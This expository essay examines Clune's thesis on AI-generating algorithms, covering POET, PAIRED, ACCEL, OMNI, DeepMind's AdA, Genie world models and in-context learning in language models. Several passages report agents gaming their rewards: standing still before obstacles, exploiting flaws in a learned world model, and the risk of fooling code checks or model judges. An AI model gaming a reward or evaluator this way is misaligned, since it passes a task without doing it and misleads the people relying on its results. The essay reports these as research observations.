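DiscoRL found better rules when it trained on more varied games, but people had made those games. Self-play supplies harder opponents without human help, but Clune objects that the game stays fixed. An agent that learns Go this way earns reward only for winning at Go, so a network that developed some skill at steering a car would get no reward for it.

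Getting beyond one game requires changing the environment too, and eventually what counts as success. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley evolved mazes alongside networks that solved them. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex, but the method didn't select for networks that improved on mazes they had already solved. It also discarded any maze that no current network could solve, even if a network could have learned to solve it with a little practice.

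Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) added that practice in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET builds on quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each of many kinds instead of one best solution overall. POET also invents the problems to be solved.

### How POET works

POET keeps a population of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and an agent. It starts with flat ground and a random network, then does three things over and over:

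1. Every agent practices on its own course, taking one step of an evolution strategy per iteration.
2. At intervals, POET randomly alters courses whose agents do well enough. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard, and it prefers courses unlike any it has had before.
3. At intervals, it also tries every agent on every other course. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over that course.

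In the experiment, each agent was a network of about 2,800 weights that controlled a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional simulation. The network received 24 numbers, ten of them from rangefinders that sensed the terrain, and drove four motors at the hips and knees. The robot earned reward for moving forward, lost a little for effort and for tilting its body, and lost 100 points if it fell. The parameters of a course set its stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness.

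Suppose the agent on flat ground scores 320. Its course can reproduce, because POET requires the agent to score at least 200. One mutation adds low stumps, and a copy of the agent scores 120. A second adds stumps and gaps, and the copy scores 20. A third makes the ground slightly rough, and the copy scores 310. POET keeps only courses where the copy scores between 50 and 300, so only the first survives. POET then tests the other agents on it, both as they are and after one step of training. If an agent from another course scores 150, POET assigns a copy of that agent to the new course. The course counts as solved when its agent reaches the end with at least 230 points.

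One transfer in the experiment shows why this helps. On flat ground, an agent had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a child course with small stumps, where the child's agent inherited the crouch and kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and, with further training, reached a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching agent on flat ground for the same 3,000 iterations without transfer, it reached only 309 and never stood up, because the flat course didn't require it.

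### Could simpler training solve the same courses?

The researchers trained new agents directly on courses that POET had invented and solved, using the same evolution strategy. They made five attempts on each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below 230. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

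A second control used a curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step toward one of POET's courses, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. Wang and colleagues graded the courses by three thresholds: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard course that researchers already considered hard. The curriculum often worked on courses that met one threshold, but it failed on those that met two or three. Without transfer, POET also solved no course that met all three. With transfer, about half of the attempts to find a better agent for a course succeeded.

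This is good evidence that useful skills can come from unexpected places, but the comparison was biased in POET's favor. Every test course was one that POET had solved, and POET cannot be directed to solve a particular course. The curriculum also received only as much computation as POET had used on the target course's ancestors, while POET was training up to 20 pairs of courses and agents in parallel. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or 61,000 core-hours.

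### Enhanced POET

The first version of POET measured novelty by comparing the parameters of courses, which works only if people have chosen parameters that matter. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compared how courses rank the agents. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with stumps.

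With three agents, the program gives the best a value of 0.5, the middle one 0 and the worst −0.5. If flat ground yields (0.5, 0, −0.5) and a course with stumps reverses the order, the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A third course with slightly higher stumps and the same ranking is at distance 0 from the second, so it adds nothing new. Calculating this distance requires no information about stumps or even walking, but on the original courses, using it took 82% more computation to produce the same variety. In a separate evaluation, a stricter test for transfers cut computation by about a fifth.

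The new measure let Enhanced POET replace the list of obstacles with a pattern-producing network like HyperNEAT's, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground. NEAT evolves the network, so the terrain can develop from simple slopes to jagged landscapes. To check whether invention continued, the researchers counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that POET later solved. In the original POET this count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000, after about 12 days on 750 cores. Direct training with either evolution strategies or PPO again solved none of the tested courses from late in the runs.

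The count is a useful measure of continued novelty, but only of novelty for these agents. A person might not call the thousandth jagged hill an invention. Wang and colleagues expect obstacle courses to run out of possibilities eventually, though they argue that the algorithm would continue in a richer world.

### Encodings that could express any environment

No setting of POET's parameters produces a door, a lake or a game of chess. The pattern-producing network can generate any terrain, but nothing else. Clune calls an encoding "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment, by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can run any program. A recurrent neural network is Turing-complete in theory, so one that generates environments could be Darwin Complete.

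This was part of the appeal of the teaching networks that Clune had offered as an example of the target-task approach. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator that turns random numbers and a label, such as "7", into an image. Each new learner trains for only 32 steps, on 128 images per step. Because each round uses a different learner, often with a different architecture, the images have to suit learners in general. The method worked best when the outer loop also chose the order of the images.

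Many of the images in the published samples can be read as odd-looking digits, although Clune, who reported the fourfold speedup, called them unrecognizable. Such and colleagues also generated images for CIFAR-10, which were unrecognizable, and used them to speed up architecture search. Among the more promising architectures, training for 128 steps on synthetic images predicted later accuracy about as well as three passes through the real ones, with a ninth of the computation. A search through random designs then took 0.67 GPU-days instead of 10 and found an equally good network, with an error of 3.84% compared with 3.88%.

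These results depend on having a target. The real digits provide an exact signal for improving the generator, and without them it would have to search a space in which nearly every environment is meaningless noise. The only reinforcement learning task that Such and colleagues tried was balancing a pole on a cart. Clune concedes that such generators may be too expressive to search, and suggests confining them to a simulator with realistic physics. That would sacrifice Darwin Completeness to give the search a better chance of success. Later projects mostly made the same tradeoff, including XLand (DeepMind's large family of generated games) and world models (networks trained to simulate an environment).

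### Rewards for an environment generator

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit one robot and one scoring formula, and someone would have to choose new ones for every other domain. Clune's most promising suggestion for a more general measure is to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if they make progress while learning it. The first condition is meant to exclude arbitrary puzzles that share nothing with the other environments, and the second, environments that are too easy or too hard.

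POET's late courses easily meet the first condition, since agents from other courses mastered them and new agents could not. But checking this condition for every candidate course would require training extra agents from scratch, which would multiply the computation needed. The two conditions also allow endless trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is learnable, and skill at the earlier ones helps.

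**Regret.** Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed rewarding the generator for the learner's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, so their system, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its score instead. If faster solutions earn more, four mazes might give these results:

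| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, both agents solve it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Medium, only the second agent solves it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long, only the second agent solves it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generator gets the highest reward for the medium maze, the easiest one that the learner cannot yet solve. Once the learner can solve it, the long maze brings the highest reward, so the difficulty rises by itself. A generator rewarded only for the learner's failures would get just as much reward for the impossible maze. In tests on human-designed mazes, PAIRED's learners solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Learners trained with a generator rewarded only for their failures solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random mazes solved neither.

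PAIRED's generator is hard to train. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which goes back to mutation. ACCEL alters courses with high estimated regret and trains one agent on all of them, using a single graphics processor. On POET's walking task, it produced and solved courses of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulated steps. However, its agent solved only 12% of newly generated courses that passed all three of POET's thresholds. POET trains specialists, each of which has to master one fixed course, so the two systems were solving different problems. Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that larger spaces of environments would need some pressure for variety, which ACCEL lacks.

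ACCEL has no second agent and estimates regret from how far the learner's results exceed its own predictions. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that such estimates can be badly wrong. In a robot navigation task, the common estimates correlated more closely with the agent's success rate than with how much it had left to learn, so agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. Exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it. For other cases, Rutherford and colleagues scored each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level solved half the time scores 0.25, one solved nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one always or never solved scores 0. Training on the highest-scoring levels beat ACCEL and similar methods in four domains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the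 same score for this reason.

This simpler score also has a weakness. A game decided by a fair coin always gets the top score because p stays at 0.5, even though an agent can learn nothing from it. Measuring the change in p instead avoids this but brings back the silverware problem.

Zhang and colleagues argue that any formula for novelty or interest will fail once an algorithm optimizes for it, because the algorithm will find cases that satisfy the formula without being novel or interesting. Their system, OMNI, instead uses a language model to pick out the tasks a person would find worth learning next, given what the agent can already do. OMNI favors tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, then multiplies the chance of choosing a task by 0.001 if the model labels it boring.

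The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers had made the boring tasks by adding numbers to the interesting ones, and a one-line rule could have filtered them out. The experiment shows that the model can detect obvious repetition, but not that it can identify a promising new direction.

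*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a successor in which a language model writes each environment as code. This encoding allows a much wider range of environments, since a program can describe doors and lakes as well as hills. A second check compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive to determine whether it is interestingly different. The check helps because a model is often better at judging ideas than producing them. Both steps still rely on a sense of what is interesting learned from human writing. This keeps the tasks relevant to people, as Clune wanted, but it may exclude tasks that look dull now and matter later, as radar did for the microwave oven. An agent or generator trained hard against the model's judgments might also learn to exploit them, as it would a formula.

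### Is this as hard as the whole problem?

These failures support a general objection to the third pillar. One might have to know most of what general intelligence requires before knowing which environments lead to it. In that case, generating the right environments for the AI-GA path would be as hard as building the mind directly.

Clune replies that people need to find only general principles for making good environments, and that this should be easier than writing out the whole curriculum by hand. The principles don't have to be right every time, because POET pursues many lines of courses at once, and most can fail as long as a few lead to progress.

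POET gives this reply some support. A preference for novelty, two limits on difficulty and a rule for transfers produced better walkers than a sensible curriculum aimed straight at the target. But that curriculum was simple, and the space was small enough for random mutations to find useful courses often. People had also fixed the robot's body, the physics and the reward for moving forward. Clune says a generator should also produce the reward, which Wang and colleagues left for future work. In POET, PAIRED and ACCEL, the generator only adjusts how hard it is to reach a goal that people have chosen. General principles for choosing goals may be much harder to find than principles for adjusting difficulty.

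## AdA: an agent trained on a vast space of generated tasks

POET's robots always had the same goal, to move forward. A few years later, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) on billions of generated tasks that differed in their goals and in the rules of their worlds. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) described the project as combining two of Clune's pillars. AdA's network develops its own way of learning, and a program selects the tasks it trains on. After training, AdA could often work out an unfamiliar task within minutes without changing its weights.

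### The XLand task space

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional environment that it sees through a low-resolution camera. A single-player task consists of a world, a goal and production rules. The world is a floor layout with objects on it. The goal is a relation between two things, such as holding a black cube or keeping a purple sphere away from a yellow pyramid, and the agent earns reward for every moment the relation holds. The production rules make objects react with one another. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear.

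The goals and rules use a small vocabulary. Objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids or walls, in black, purple or yellow. They can touch, be within a meter of each other, or be in view of each other, and a player can hold or see them. Any of these relations can be negated. Even so, they combine into at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, not counting the floor layouts.

To make a task, a program picks a random goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger in order. It scatters up to ten irrelevant objects around the world and adds dead-end rules that use up objects the agent needs. Finally, it hides all or part of some rules.

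In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of the test tasks the team wrote by hand, the player has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One of two hidden rules turns a certain pair of objects into a black cube. The other destroys objects needed for the first, so a player who triggers it can no longer succeed in that attempt. The floor has drops that the player can go down but not back up, and much of the world is out of sight. After each attempt, the task restarts with the same hidden rules.

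With one or two attempts, AdA tried combinations of objects and found either the solution or the dead end. With more attempts, it fetched the right pair by a more direct route and so held the cube for longer. When it had eight attempts, its score on the last one was close to that of a copy of AdA given extra training on the test tasks.

### Learning through memory

AdA learns in the same way as the recurrent networks that played slot machines in 2016. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, which traces the methods that led to AdA, treats RL², Duan and colleagues' version, as the first landmark of this memory-based family. Each of AdA's episodes consists of one to six attempts at the same task, called trials, which last 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between trials, but AdA's memory resets only when a new episode begins.

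A simplified version of Wrong Pair Disappears shows why this teaches a network to experiment. Suppose there are only two pairs to try, the wrong one ruins the trial, and the right one earns 20 points. A network that retains nothing between trials averages 10 points per trial, or 60 over six trials. A network that retains the result of its first trial also averages 10 points in that trial, but the result identifies the right pair even if the first choice was wrong, so the network earns 20 points in each of the other five trials, for an average total of 110. The outer loop, a reinforcement learning algorithm called Muesli, therefore favors weights that make the network store the results of early attempts and use them later.

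AdA does not seem to adjust its exploration to the number of trials it has left. It receives that number as an input, yet it scored the same on the first trial whether that trial was its only one or the first of eight. With eight trials, it could have given up some reward in the first to gather more information for the rest. The team suggests that this strategy may not be worthwhile in XLand, or that their training discouraged it by rewarding every trial and giving less weight to later rewards.

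How well the agent adapted depended heavily on its type of memory. A plain recurrent network, similar to those of 2016, could not adapt to XLand's tasks. A Transformer, which can look back directly at stored activity from earlier steps, adapted best. Adding a similar lookup to the recurrent network removed most of the difference. People chose these architectures, so the project left out Clune's first pillar, learning the architecture.

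### Choosing tasks and starting from a teacher

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team compared two ways of filtering them. One method runs AdA on a candidate task ten times, along with a dummy player that does nothing. It keeps the task only if AdA's scores vary, differ enough from the dummy's, and are not high too often.

The other method, prioritized level replay, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains AdA only on those. It estimates regret from errors in AdA's predictions of its own reward. Suppose AdA expects 5 more points, receives nothing on the next step, and then expects 9. With a discount of 10% per step, the later estimate is worth 8.1, so the error is 3.1. The method counts only errors in the last trial, because errors are normal while AdA is still exploring, but errors at the end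 suggest that it has more to learn.

Both filters did much better than random selection, and replay did best, especially when AdA had many trials. The selected tasks also became more complex as AdA improved, although neither filter selected for complexity. The success of replay in XLand may not be typical, given what Rutherford and colleagues later found about such estimates in other domains.

Large networks also needed a teacher, a smaller network that the team first trained from scratch for 25 billion steps. During AdA's first 4 billion steps, the team penalized AdA when its action probabilities differed from the teacher's in the same situation. This is a form of distillation, the training of one network to imitate another. AdA still chose its own actions and earned its own rewards, so it could go on to surpass the teacher.

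In the two-player version of XLand, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both learned from scratch, but better when training began with distillation from a teacher. Distillation helped even when the student and teacher were the same size and the comparison included the teacher's training steps. The team suspects that early experience leaves a network with poor internal representations that are hard to replace, and that a student with a good teacher never acquires them.

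### How well AdA adapted

The main single-player version had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the Transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. If each step is one of AdA's decisions, at 7.5 per second, that is over 400 years of play. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUs, including a week for the teacher, or about 74 device-months. This is similar to the 85 chip-months for Disco103. AdA was still improving when training ended.

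The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Extra trials improved its performance on over 80% of them, and the second trial helped most. On first attempts, AdA matched an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not make it worse at them. The team scored AdA relative to a copy that had trained further on the test tasks, so a high score means that AdA came close to what its own network could achieve, which may still be poor on a hard task.

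For a comparison with people, 100 players attempted 30 hand-written tasks after practicing on 23 others. On most tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial at least as steeply as the players did, particularly over the first few trials. The test conditions didn't clearly favor either side. The players saw sharper images and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules, but they complained of lag. AdA, however, had centuries of simulated practice in XLand, while the players had the 23 practice tasks and everything they knew from ordinary life. The result shows that, as Clune expected, an inefficient outer loop can produce a fast learner, in this case one about as fast as people in one narrow domain.

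A second version of AdA trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative two-player tasks. Pairs of agents learned to divide the work during an episode, for example by passing objects over a wall, although their only incentive was a shared reward.

The team then varied the scale of training in several experiments:

| What they increased | Range | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 to 265 million | Higher scores, with larger gains when AdA had more trials |
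| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even when a whole episode already fit in memory |
| Training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, with a larger gain for the larger network |
| Maximum trials per training episode | 6 to 24 | With a longer memory, continued improvement over more than 30 minutes of play |

The first two relationships were roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, like the scaling laws of language models. But the largest network was not always the best choice once the team accounted for its extra computation.

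In another experiment, which bears more directly on the third pillar, the team replaced the varied worlds with a single empty room and kept the number of tasks the same by changing where the objects started. In the empty room, performance began to fall above 42 million Transformer parameters. In the varied worlds, it kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size compared. The two sets of networks had different teachers, so the cause is uncertain, but the result suggests that a generator has to supply real variety rather than just a large number of similar tasks.

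### Where AdA's skill ends

People wrote the physics, the vocabulary, the task sampler and the two filters, and chose the network, the Muesli algorithm and the set of actions. The curriculum only selects from the tasks the sampler produces, so it cannot add a new kind of object, relation or goal. AdA is stronger evidence for the second pillar than for the third, because its outer loop produced a learning procedure that nobody wrote, while its environments came from a grammar that people had designed with adaptation in mind.

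The team tested AdA only in XLand. It could not easily be used in another game, because it receives its goal as six coded numbers and the production rules as a table in XLand's format. Its failures within XLand also suggest that its abilities are narrow. People could solve Spacer Tool, a test task that requires using one object to move another, but AdA couldn't. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks.

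Demonstrations did not remove these limits. When a copy of AdA with more training played the first trial, AdA learned by watching through its own camera and did better afterwards, though not as well as the demonstrator. Early tests with human demonstrators produced some remarkable successes, but the team concluded that demonstrations could not make up for what the training tasks lacked.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on how reusable such skills are in a different simulated physics. It trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional tasks. The generator assembles shapes, joints, motors and thrusters into anything from a walking robot to a simple video game. The agent solved some unseen human-designed tasks without further training. With further training, it also mastered some that an agent starting from scratch could not learn. Broad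 practice clearly helped, but every task used the same simulator and had the same goal of making a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red ones.

### Environments written as code

XLand's goals are limited to relations between two things. In *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model writes the reward as well as the world, so goals can take other forms, such as crossing a bridge or clearing a table.

Code also gives the trainer exact information, because a program can check whether a box is on a shelf by reading its coordinates. But the language model has to write both the world and the check correctly. If the check accepts a box that is falling past the shelf, the agent may learn to throw boxes. The simulator and the agent's body still limit what the program can express. For a cooking task, for example, someone or something has to write rules for how food behaves.

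### Worlds generated as video

With a world model, nobody has to write those rules. The model is a network that has learned to predict what an agent will see next from what it has seen so far and the action it takes. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that the model simulates everything, from spilled water to a rolling ball, without a game engine. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, generates a world from a text description and lets a person or agent move through it in real time.

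Google DeepMind combined Genie 3 with SIMA 2, an agent that plays games from the images on the screen using a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a Gemini language model, mainly on recordings of people playing. On games from its training, SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to human players. It could also act in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, which were unlike its training games, but the team judged this by watching examples and did not measure a success rate.

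SIMA 2 can then continue learning without new human recordings. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, another model scores the attempt, and the results become training data. Google DeepMind (2025) says this process also worked in newly created Genie worlds. The loop comes closer to Clune's proposal than XLand does, since models supply the world, the task and the reward. The SIMA Team cites Clune's 2019 paper for the idea that better world models and better agents could keep improving each other.

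But SIMA 2 is a less clear test of the outer loop than AdA, which learned everything from generated tasks. SIMA 2 starts with what Gemini learned from human data, so generated environments may contribute little to its success in an unfamiliar world. The scoring is also less reliable than in XLand, where the program tracks the position of every object. A world model produces only images and sound, so another model has to use these to judge whether the agent succeeded, which carries the same risk of exploitation as in OMNI.

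No published measurement appears to show that practice in Genie worlds makes an agent better at ordinary games or at controlling a real robot. Older work shows that transfer from a world model is possible on a small scale. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of a video game, and it could then dodge them in the game itself. At first, the agent found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing, which didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber got good transfer by making the model more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit. They could check the result because their model imitated an existing game, but a world generated from a sentence has no original to check against.

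Genie worlds also restrict what an agent can practice. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reported in August 2025 that agents could only navigate, and that complex interactions among several agents remained a research problem. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, lets users change the weather or add people and objects while the simulation runs. *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026) reports that it stays consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. In one demonstration, the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke an instruction into steps and Genie 4 generated images of a humanoid robot carrying them out in a board game, but no robot learned from this simulation. Google first gave access to selected testers, then opened Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of its most expensive plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

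Two minutes is long enough for one of AdA's trials but not for six, which can take four minutes. Restarting the world for each trial would help only if its hidden rules stayed the same, since an agent cannot learn from a failed experiment if the objects react differently next time. XLand's rules are guaranteed to stay the same because they are written in code. In Genie 4, details and objects can still drift as a simulation goes on.

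## Large language models as evidence for and against the thesis

DeepMind trained AdA on generated tasks so that it would learn to adapt without changing its weights. GPT-3 had shown a similar ability three years earlier, although OpenAI trained it only to predict text. Whether GPT-3's ability supports Clune's thesis depends on what the ability is and where it came from.

### Learning from a prompt

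A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from those before it. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The weights then stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. A prompt might read "c!a.t = cat, h/ou!se = house, ga.r!den =". The prompt doesn't state the task, but a good model continues with "garden".

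*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested models on removing stray symbols. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply in larger models.

This kind of adaptation helps a model predict ordinary text. If a phrasebook lists English phrases with their French translations, a model that uses the pattern in the first ten lines will predict the eleventh better. Each document therefore works like a short task. The weight updates are the outer loop, and the model's computation while it reads one document is the inner loop. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in these terms and called the inner loop "in-context learning".

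GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its prompts usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. On the quiz TriviaQA it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat systems trained specifically for such quizzes. A few sample questions cannot teach a model the answers to other questions, so the examples probably helped by showing GPT-3 what sort of answer to give. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. It would be a learning algorithm in Clune's sense only if it learns the task from the prompt.

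### What the inner loop computes

In one simplified setting, researchers have identified the inner algorithm exactly. Attention, the operation at the center of a transformer, lets each token collect information from other tokens. In linear attention, the simplified version, a token collects

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q),

where q is computed from the token itself, and kᵢ and vᵢ are computed from each of the others.

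Suppose the prompt gives two points on a line through the origin, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the task is to predict y at x = 3. A learner with one weight w, starting at 0, could take one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error. With a learning rate of 0.4, w becomes 0.4 × ½ × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3, and the prediction is 3 × 3 = 9. An attention layer can set k to each example's x, v to its y multiplied by 0.2, and q to the new x. It then produces the same answer, 0.6 × (1 × 3) + 1.2 × (2 × 3) = 9, without changing any weights.

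*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives hand-derived weights that make a linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent, and tests whether training finds the same solution. The researchers trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten inputs and ten examples. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate, even on data outside its training range. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the hand-derived ones. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps. The paper limits its conclusion to small transformers and simple regression.

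Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that examples in a GPT model's prompt act like an implicit round of fine-tuning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) disputed this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the language model LLaMA-7B's answers changed when they rearranged the examples. They also noted that the hand-built solution needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's have far fewer. The second objection is weaker, since a network could spread the same calculation over many weights. Even for plain regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method that takes the curvature of the error into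 account.

The inner algorithm in Clune's second pillar need not be gradient descent. If training produced a different algorithm, it would be a better example of an outer loop going beyond what people had designed.

### What makes the ability appear

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They showed a transformer eight handwritten characters with their labels, then asked for the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. To test for in-context learning, they used characters that were not in the training data and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in every sequence.

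The network learned to use the context only when the data had two properties of natural language. The data had to be "bursty", meaning that a character often appeared several times in one sequence, as a name does in a news story, and it had to contain many different characters, each of them rare. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning but made the network worse at memorizing labels. It could do both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in English. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, did not learn to use the context.

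People designed the transformer, although nobody designed English to have these statistics. The recurrent networks that learned to play slot machines show that other architectures can learn in context when researchers build the training tasks for that purpose. Learning in context from natural data seems to depend more on the architecture.

More recent experiments suggest an answer to the question the GPT-3 team left open. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one table from a fixed set, and the table gave the probability of each symbol coming after another. When the set was small, the network identified the table in use and recalled it from its weights, a method that failed on new tables. When the set was large enough, the network predicted the next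 symbol from what had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which worked for any table. For sets of intermediate size, it learned the general method first and switched to memorizing only with further training. The two methods used different circuits.

A transformer can learn a new task or only recognize one from its training, depending on how varied that training was. AutoML-Zero's search had already shown the same pattern. It hard-coded the answer into the program when given one task, and produced a program that could learn when given a hundred.

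*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-context learning follows predictably from training on varied sequences. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains a network's choice of strategy as the best adaptation to the data within its computational limits. But most of this work uses toy data, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that experiments on in-context learning often reach contradictory conclusions because small changes in the setup can change the results. Generality is also relative because, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out, a problem can be new to the inner loop but of a kind that the outer loop has trained on many times.

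Learning a new subject from a prompt is much harder than picking up a format. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 documents containing knowledge that could not have been in the models' training data, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented product. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the 1,899 tasks. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On tasks that required finding laws in data or working inside a simulated environment, the average was 11.8%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) reported that twelve existing methods gave only limited gains over putting the whole document in the prompt. Models have improved since GPT-5.1, so the exact scores are out of date, but the results give some support to Byrnes's doubt that temporary activity is enough for learning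 many new ideas that build on one another.

### Do language models vindicate Clune?

The argument that large language models support the thesis begins with the trend from designed to learned systems. GPT-3 has no hand-written grammar, dictionary or database of facts. It also has no module for planning, causal reasoning or theory of mind, which are all on Clune's list of building blocks that people might have to supply. Training on a lot of data with one simple objective produced at least some of each. It also produced an inner learning algorithm that OpenAI's researchers had not programmed, as the second pillar calls for.

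Clune also suggests that an environment generator could draw on the internet. Next-token prediction is a crude way to do this, since it turns every web page into a training task without anyone having to write a reward.

The case against the thesis is that people made most of the choices that Clune wanted to automate. They designed the transformer, chose Adam to train it and selected the training text. At least nine of the components in GPT-3 are on Clune's list for the manual path: attention, skip connections, normalization, activation functions, careful starting weights, Adam, a learning-rate schedule, regularization and unsupervised learning. Nine is far fewer than sixty, and combining them did not take an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. That greatly weakens his argument that the second phase of the manual path might be impossibly hard.

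The third pillar played no part in large language models at first. Clune called AI-GAs "a bet on learning in simulated worlds", in which general intelligence would arise before any contact with the real world. GPT-3 instead learned from text that people had written about the real world. Clune also wrote that no amount of computation spent on recognizing images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly produce a sentient machine, but that an AI-GA might. This claim is about sentience rather than intelligence, so it is not a failed prediction, but it shows that in 2019 he did not regard training on text as a form of AI-GA.

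He also described a third route, the "mimic path", in which neuroscientists copy the brain in as much detail as possible. Language models do not fit neatly into any of his three routes, since they imitate what people have written instead of how brains work.

Human text is a product of biological evolution and culture. A model that learns long division from textbooks has not had to discover arithmetic, so its success is weak evidence about whether an algorithm could produce intelligence without people to learn from.

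Large language models seem to me to be stronger evidence against the thesis than for it, because people, not algorithms, did most of the designing. They do support the broader claim that learned knowledge beats hand-coded knowledge, and they provide the most useful learned learning algorithm so far.

### A shortcut into an AI-GA

Clune has responded by building on these models. At OpenAI he led a team that trained a network on recordings of people playing Minecraft and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Discussing the project on the podcast TalkRL, he said that "AI sees further by standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets". His lecture *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* covers what such models make possible for open-ended algorithms and AI-GAs.

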